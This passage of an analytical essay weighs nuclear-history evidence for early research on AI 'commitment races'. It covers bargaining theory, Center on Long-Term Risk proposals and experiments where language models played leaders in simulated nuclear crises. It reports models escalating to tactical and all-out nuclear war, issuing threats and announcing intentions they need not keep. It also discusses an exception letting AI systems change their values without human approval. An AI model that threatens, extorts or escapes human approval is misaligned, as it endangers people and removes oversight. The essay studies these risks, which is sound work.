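Thomas's readers found some room for disagreement. Philosophers have rival rules for how people should reason about their place among all the observers who might exist. One reader, Lukas Finnveden, worked through a case with two planets and a 50% initial chance that the risk was high. Surviving one period lowered that chance to 36% under one rule and 38.5% under another. Another reader traced the gap to a separate puzzle about how many observers there will ever be. The chance would stay at 50%, as a full shadow requires, only under a rule by which people first take for granted that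 somebody is alive at this date and then ask what kind of world that person lives in. The same reader doubted that anyone had defended such a rule.

Thomas's argument is convincing. Anyone who wants to raise an estimate of nuclear risk on the grounds that only survivors can make one should first explain why Jack and Jill ought to disagree.

### Ordinary survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is still a problem in other settings, even if we reject the anthropic shadow. Suppose an insurer interviews the captains of 100 ships that returned to port and finds that none of them hit a rock. If 120 ships set out, the interviews are badly misleading, and the insurer can correct the error by counting the missing ships. But a captain who has made the voyage safely twenty times has evidence that the route is fairly safe, even though a captain who drowned couldn't have reported it.

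The count of nuclear wars since 1945 is complete, like the captain's record. It covers every year, and no government could have hidden a nuclear attack on a city. The list of near misses is probably incomplete, like the interviews. Lundgren tried to correct for this by assuming that a list of 20 mostly American mishaps had about as many Soviet counterparts.

Missing incidents can bias an estimate in either direction. Adding unrecorded false alarms that officers dismissed at once would lower the estimated chance that an alarm misleads anyone, while adding one that someone believed would raise it. In Lundgren's model, a second mistake among the same 100 units would raise the chance per unit from 1.4% to 2.4%.

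### A nuclear war would leave survivors

Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow over nuclear war would be partial. Scouras finds no credible scenario in which a nuclear war leaves no humans to repopulate the earth. But Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that a commission of 37 experts convened by The Lancet warned that nuclear war could end humanity "as we know it" by 2100. That phrase still allows for survivors, who would know that there had been a war.

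Defenders of the shadow reply that a war could distort the record just by reducing the number of people who study it. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues that this applies to any past threat that would have greatly reduced the world's population. One commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* guesses that after a war with a billion deaths, a tenth as many people would be interested in such questions. We can calculate the size of this effect by setting P at 50% and using Q for the share of observers who remain.

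| Share of observers who remain after a war | Factor by which the record would understate the risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 5.5 |

The third row roughly matches an estimate in *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* that an all-out war would kill about 70% of the world's population. So even if we accept the shadow argument, the correction for such a war would be about a factor of two, which is no larger than the difference between the two standard priors.

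The record since 1945 also contains no small uses of nuclear weapons, and survivorship bias can't explain their absence. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo and the war had not escalated, nearly everyone alive in 1962 would have survived to read about it. The same is true of a single nuclear strike in the Kargil crisis. If governments often came close to using nuclear weapons, we would expect to know of at least one case in which they used them and the war stayed limited.

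### Whether survival is evidence

*We live in the luckiest timeline*, a popular version of the argument, goes further than Ćirković and colleagues. It claims that we can learn "basically zero" about the probability of such disasters from having survived the Cold War, because we could only be alive in a world that survived it.

The popular claim is strange when applied to large risks. Suppose someone in 1945 was 99% sure that the risk of nuclear war was 10% a year, and thought there was a 1% chance that it was only 0.1% a year. The chance of 81 years without a war is about one in 5,000 at the higher risk and 92% at the lower. By 2026 this person should have only about 2% confidence in the higher figure, whereas the popular claim implies that they should still be 99% sure.

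It also has the odd consequence that two people could agree on every fact about the Cold War and still have to disagree about how dangerous it was. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* considers a family whose shop in Washington would have put it in the path of any nuclear attack. By the commenter's reasoning, the absence of a war is weaker evidence of low risk for this family than for one in New Zealand, which would probably have survived the war. Thomas's argument avoids this disagreement because both families can count their own survival as evidence.

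The popular claim contains a sound warning against complacency. At a risk of 1% a year, the world had a 44% chance of getting through the past 81 years without a nuclear war, and has the same chance of getting through the next 81. Having survived is a reason to doubt that the risk was ever 10% a year, but not to think that it is negligible.

### From total risk to the risk from commitment

These estimates combine all causes of nuclear war, so they don't measure the danger of commitment. To find out whether commitments raise the risk, we would have to compare years with and without them, but neither group contains a nuclear war. Suppose governments were tightly bound to dangerous policies in 30 of the 81 years. The upper bound would be 9.5% a year for those 30 years and 5.7% for the other 51, only because the second group is larger. If tight commitments had tripled the risk from 0.5% to 1.5%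 a year, the chance of getting through those 30 years without a nuclear war would have fallen only from 86% to 64%.

Lundgren's model puts the risk of nuclear war by mishap at 70.7% if the whole Cold War had taken place under pressure to launch on warning, and at 18.0% if none of it had. Launch on warning is a standing policy of the kind that people who warn about commitment have in mind. The large difference follows from Lundgren's own assumptions, one of which is that a false warning of attack is five times as likely as an ordinary crisis mishap to mislead someone. The figures therefore illustrate a belief about the danger of launch on warning and are not independent evidence for it.

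In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert expected a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and expected a 20% reduction if every nuclear-armed state reviewed its safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use. Such a review might well find a rule like the one that put nuclear missiles on American fighters over Alaska in 1962, but Williams and colleagues did not ask how much of the risk such rules cause.

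There may be no single answer to how much of the risk comes from errors and how much from commitments. The model of Baum and colleagues multiplies the rate of false beliefs by the chance that a government acts on one. Errors mostly affect the first number, and commitments such as launch on warning mostly affect the second. Halving either number halves the product, and reducing either to zero removes that part of the risk. It is therefore as accurate to blame all of that part on faulty satellites as to blame all of it on the policy of trusting them.

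## Using the cases in the argument for early work on AI commitments

The two texts that argue most directly for early work on AI commitments rely on game theory and on how destructive a conflict between powerful AI systems could be. Neither mentions 1914, the Cuban missile crisis or a nuclear near miss.

### The argument as its authors make it

*The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters more to them. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to whoever commits later. "First" here has little to do with timing, because an agent that studies its rival before committing will adapt to whatever the rival has already decided. The agent therefore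 has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The well-known Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each party 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets 67 and B gets 33. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A claims 67 and B claims 50, for a total of 117. Each is then a bully by the other's rule, and both are committed to fighting, although neither rule is unreasonable.

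The human examples in the post are a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and a friend's threat during a board game. Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among humans today. He answers that an AI system could bind itself just by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among humans, especially under anarchy. Historical cases would help support this point, but he gives none, and he justifies more research by the size of the stakes.

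The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about a more specific loss. Its April 2026 agenda is about "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In one example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree to fight without the device if they clash. Neither would lose bargaining power, and the clash would do less damage. A party could also adopt a surrogate goal, something it would not otherwise care about, so that others threaten that goal instead of what it values.

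AI systems or their developers might rule out such arrangements by committing too hastily. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests adding an exception for cases where the system cannot consult a human.

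The only historical precedents in the agenda are single combat and counting coup, a custom in which Plains warriors won honor by touching an enemy without killing him. They are precedents for the remedy, because both limited the damage of a fight, but they are not evidence that hasty commitments lead to disaster.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), an earlier agenda from the same organization, approached commitment races through the game of Chicken and also drew on bargaining theories of war. Clifton posed open questions about history, such as whether laws and norms about what people may commit to had ever been different, and what followed. All three arguments would be just as strong if timetables had nothing to do with the First World War.

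### Writers who do use the missile crisis

Recent writing on AI and national security relies much more on the Cold War. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present with the years around 1962 and expects a similar crisis over Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) take two opposite views on how fast AI development should go. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, uses both 1914 and the missile crisis to argue that the main danger is human misjudgment.

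| Writer | What the Cold War taught | Advice for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | Superpower rivalry reached the brink in 1962, and arms control later stabilized it | Binding agreements among AI companies and between the United States and China |
| Sarah Kreps | Uncertainty about the other side led to repeated crises from 1945 to 1962 | Faster and more open development, so that rivals can see each other's progress |
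| Miles Brundage | Governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the missile crisis | Agree on safety standards before a crisis, and treat speed as a danger |
| Singer | American officials proposed their most dangerous options in the first days, then dropped them | Worry about weapons that leave leaders less time to decide |

Kreps and Brundage can't both be right about speed, but we can't use the missile crisis to settle their disagreement, because Kennedy and Khrushchev faced both uncertainty and time pressure. A faster AI race might reduce the uncertainty while making the time pressure worse.

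All four write mainly about governments and companies, and none uses the crisis to show that AI systems will bind themselves too early. Brundage's remark about hotlines comes closest to supporting early work, because governments neglected a cheap precaution until they had a scare. But it doesn't show that a hotline in 1961 would have prevented the crisis.

### Four links in the case for urgency

The case for starting work now depends on four claims: that clashing commitments between AI systems could cause a catastrophe, that AI systems or their developers will make such commitments before anyone has worked out how to bargain safely, that the commitments will be hard to undo, and that work done now will change the outcome. The historical cases support some of these claims much more than others.

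| Link | What the historical cases add | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Some: commitments have made errors and wars more dangerous, as with B-59 and perhaps Germany's attack in the west | Game theory; experiments with AI systems |
| Commitments will come early | Very little: the war plans of 1914 took years of staff work | Tests of whether AI systems commit before gathering information |
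| They will be hard to undo | Mixed: Moscow could not reach B-59, but Kennedy kept control over the pace of the quarantine | Technical research on how AI systems could bind their successors |
| Work now changes the outcome | Very little: hotlines came after the missile crisis, and nobody can rerun it with one | Trials of particular remedies |

Suppose someone gives the first link a probability of 60%, and the others 40%, 50% and 10%, each assuming the earlier links hold. The probability of all four is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.2%. If the historical cases proved the first link beyond doubt, the total would rise only to 2%. Raising the last link from 10% to 20% would instead bring it to 2.4%. With numbers like these, finding out whether any remedy works matters more than settling what happened in July 1914.

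### A worked update

We can calculate how much the cases should change someone's mind about the danger alone. Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that hasty commitments between AI systems will cause a catastrophe unless somebody works on the problem early.

| Likelihood ratio of the historical cases | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 to 19 | 6% |
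| 2 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 to 19 | 34% |

A likelihood ratio of 10 would mean that the historical record is ten times as likely if AI commitments are heading for disaster as it is if they aren't. A ratio that high is hard to defend, given how people choose their cases, what historians dispute, and how AI systems differ from states.

The earlier analysis of 1914 tested the claim about states, that rigid commitments are a leading cause of great-power wars. If timetables certainly caused the war, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim was 4, because the chance of a war having such a cause was 60% if the claim were true and 15% if it were false. But this treats 1914 as a random draw from great-power wars, when people cite it because it seems to fit the claim. Someone who searched ten independent wars for one caused by timetables would almost certainly find one if the claim were true,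 and would have an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of finding one if it were false, so the ratio for finding one is only about 1.25.

Disagreement among historians also lowers the ratio. Even if 1914 had been chosen at random, the ratio would be only 1.5 for a reader who is 60% sure of the timetable reading.

The main reason to give the historical cases less weight is that they involve states, not AI systems. Future AI systems might be able to rewrite their own motives and inspect each other's source code, which the states in these crises could not do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists further differences that matter in a conflict between AI systems and humans. AI capabilities are hard to measure and may jump suddenly. AI systems may also have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would lack obvious limits that each could expect the other to respect. Some of these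 differences would make AI conflict more dangerous than war between states, and the ability to verify each other's commitments might make it less dangerous, but both kinds of difference weaken the inference from states to AI systems.

To put a number on this, let *a* be the probability that rigid commitments are a leading cause of great-power wars if the claim about AI is true, and *b* the probability if it is false. If the historical evidence has a ratio of L for the claim about states, and bears on AI only through that claim, its ratio for the claim about AI is:

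(aL + 1 − a)/(bL + 1 − b)

| Evidence about states | Loose connection (a = 60%, b = 50%) | Close connection (a = 80%, b = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fitting war found among ten (L = 1.25) | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| A random war certainly caused by timetables (L = 4) | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Proof of the claim about states | 1.2 | 2 |

The ratio can't exceed 1.2 with the loose connection, however good the history is. A ratio of 2 requires both a close connection and proof about states, which nobody has. A ratio of 10 would require the claim about states to be at least ten times as probable if the claim about AI is true as if it is false.

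The other cases might add a little. B-59 probably applies to AI better than 1914 does, because its officers, like an AI system that its developers can no longer reach or correct, held authority that nobody could withdraw. Most readers already accept that careful organizations can create such arrangements. For them, a factor of 1.2 is fairly generous, and it raises 5% to 6%. A reader who thought that careful organizations never do this should learn more from B-59.

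### When a small update matters

Whether that one percentage point matters depends on what the reader is deciding. Suppose preventing the catastrophe is worth 100,000 units, and a research program would lower its probability by one hundredth of its current value. At 5%, the program is worth 50 units (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.01). Updating from 5% by a ratio of 1.2 raises the program's worth to about 59 units, and updating by a ratio of 10 raises it to about 345.

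The historical cases affect whether the program is worth funding only if it costs between 50 and 59 units, or if a funder is comparing it with something else of nearly equal value. At 5 units, the program is worth funding under any interpretation of 1914, and at 400 it would not be worth funding even if the ratio were 10.

Much of what the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes would take little effort. It wants to test current models for hasty commitments, put good explanations of safe Pareto improvements into training data, and persuade developers to keep options open where this has little downside. It says it is not pushing for expensive or far-reaching changes to how companies train AI. The historical cases are hardly needed to justify such measures. But a general ban on binding agreements between AI systems could have serious downsides and would need much better evidence than these cases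 can provide.

High stakes also reduce the need for historical evidence. If preventing the catastrophe were worth 100 times as much, a program costing 55 units would be worth funding at a probability of 0.055% instead of 5.5%. But the same argument applies to any other catastrophe of that size, so it can't show that commitments deserve money ahead of other risks, such as engineered pandemics. To choose between them, a funder still has to compare the probabilities and how much the work on each would achieve.

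### Objections and replies

A forum post from April 2025 is titled "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. This is a natural objection. If we can see that two incompatible demands lead to ruin, a much more intelligent system should see it too.

Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead AI systems to act before they are wise enough to see the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but doubts that this is overwhelmingly likely, because less capable systems or humans may already have ruled those improvements out. Both replies assume that early commitments will bind later and more capable systems. If a successor can revise what its predecessor promised, the objection succeeds, and the historical record is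 mixed on whether commitments can be undone.

Trachtenberg argues that leaders in 1914 understood the danger and gambled anyway. If he is right, seeing a danger is not always enough to avoid it. But those leaders had no way to agree to simulate a war instead of fighting it, which more capable AI systems might be able to do.

Kokotajlo also considers a cleverer version of the objection. An AI system that accepts the argument "commit now, before the others do" might accept many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so be incapable of hurting anyone. He replies only that we should hope so but not count on it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it gives no reason to think the objection is wrong.

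Another objection is that slowing down commitments could block useful ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes this, and one of its own remedies is an example. Surrogate goals arguably work only if a party adopts them before making any other commitment about bargaining. A party that already knows threats will target a goal it doesn't really care about has less reason to moderate its demands, so advising it to wait before committing would be a mistake. The Center responds by focusing on clear mistakes by AI models rather than on their bargaining behavior in general.

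The possibility that research does harm can matter more than anything in the historical record. If the research program above had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected value at 5% would fall from 50 units to 10, a drop of 40, whereas the update from history added only 9.

The same history can also support an argument for stronger commitments. Ferguson starts from the missile crisis and ends by recommending binding agreements. He also fears that China might act against Taiwan before the American lead in AI grows, which is the logic of the preventive-war reading of 1914. Goldstein likewise expects AI systems and humans to have trouble making credible bargains while their relative power is changing. Clifton notes that enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced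 AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can help parties cooperate but also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

This objection is sound against anyone who wants less commitment across the board, but it is much weaker against research into which kinds of commitment are safe. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), software agents propose a joint plan that binds them only if every agent accepts it. Under this rule, two parties could never both lock in demands for 60% of the same resource. The rule needs an enforcer, and in the paper the simulated environment fills that role. Rival AI developers would have to build an equivalent and stop their systems from making commitments outside it.

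### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments on AI systems don't require an inference from states to machines. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced an intention, which it was free to ignore. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

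The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

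Gemini's 7% represents a single deliberate choice. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents in which the program escalated an already extreme move. Singer writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and posturing. Payne reports the use of weapons separately.

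Threats mostly failed, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. Restraint didn't work either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced moderate moves and then made them. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of those games against other models. This result doesn't fit the assumption that a reputation for caution makes conflict less likely.

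With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six games out of eight. This seems to support the worry about haste, but the sample is tiny. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three games without a deadline and won all three with one. If its three wins had fallen at random among those six games, the chance of all three coming in the games with a deadline would have been one in 20. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story.

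His claim that credibility on both sides can speed up escalation is weaker still. It relies on the games in which models played themselves, one for each model. Claude's opponents had generally found it credible, and its game against itself turned nuclear on turn 4. But Gemini was the least credible model, and its game against itself turned nuclear sooner, on turn 1.

The game's most important limit for the argument about commitments is that no player could bind itself. A model could announce a threat, but it made a new choice every turn. The game therefore tests how models handle threats and reputations, not whether they would give up the ability to back down. The models were also playing assigned characters, some of them risk-seeking, in a story with no real victims.

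Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison, but he describes two earlier studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and found that the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

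Singer thinks such studies have little to do with real decisions, because no political leader would let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or follow its advice against their own judgment. He also points out that there is no data from nuclear wars to train one on. These are good reasons not to treat the tournament as a forecast of the next missile crisis. They matter less to the argument about AI commitments, which concerns AI systems that bargain for themselves or for people who have delegated the task to them.

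### Experiments on bargaining

Companies are already starting to delegate some bargaining to AI agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies language models that bargain over supply contracts when each side has private information. It treats an agent's capability, its provider and how a company configures it as separate matters, and rejects the idea that a more capable agent is simply a better bargainer.

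The paper also suggests, as a hypothesis for further testing, that ordinary engineering choices may work as commitments. A company might limit its agent to a fixed number of rounds, or install a check that blocks any deal below a certain profit. An agent that can't accept a bad price is bound in much the way Schelling described, perhaps without anyone having intended a bargaining tactic. If this is right, commitments may indeed come early and with little thought, but they would also be easy to undo, because an engineer can change the setting the next day.

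*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language models write binding contracts with each other. Its test, CT-Bench, has self-interested agents bargain over several resources at once, so that both can gain from a deal. Across models of different sizes, the agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal. However, the paper is about gains from cooperation, and poor performance in such a test is very different from a catastrophic clash.

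None of these experiments directly tests the worry about hasty commitments. In a better test, researchers would give two models the power to lock a successor into a demand, delay telling each model what the other has done, and count how often the models lock in incompatible demands. Researchers could vary the delay, the stakes and the advice the models receive, and repeat the test hundreds of times, whereas the crisis of July 1914 cannot be rerun. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans similar tests, starting with simple conversations and moving on to richer settings, including Project Kahn, the simulation behind Payne's tournament.

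The Center warns that it is unclear how well evidence from current models will carry over to future ones. This is a problem for experiments too, but researchers can repeat them on each new model to see whether the results hold.

A good experiment can also count against the claim. Suppose such a test has an 80% chance of finding frequent clashes if the claim about AI commitments is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Frequent clashes would then raise the reader's probability for the claim from 5% to about 10%, and few clashes would lower it to 1.7%. The research program that costs 55 units would be worth about 95 if clashes were frequent and 17 if they were few, so it would be worth funding only if they were frequent. Because the connection between states and AI systems is loose, even proof that rigid commitments are not a leading cause of great-power wars would lower the reader's probability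 only from 5% to 4%.
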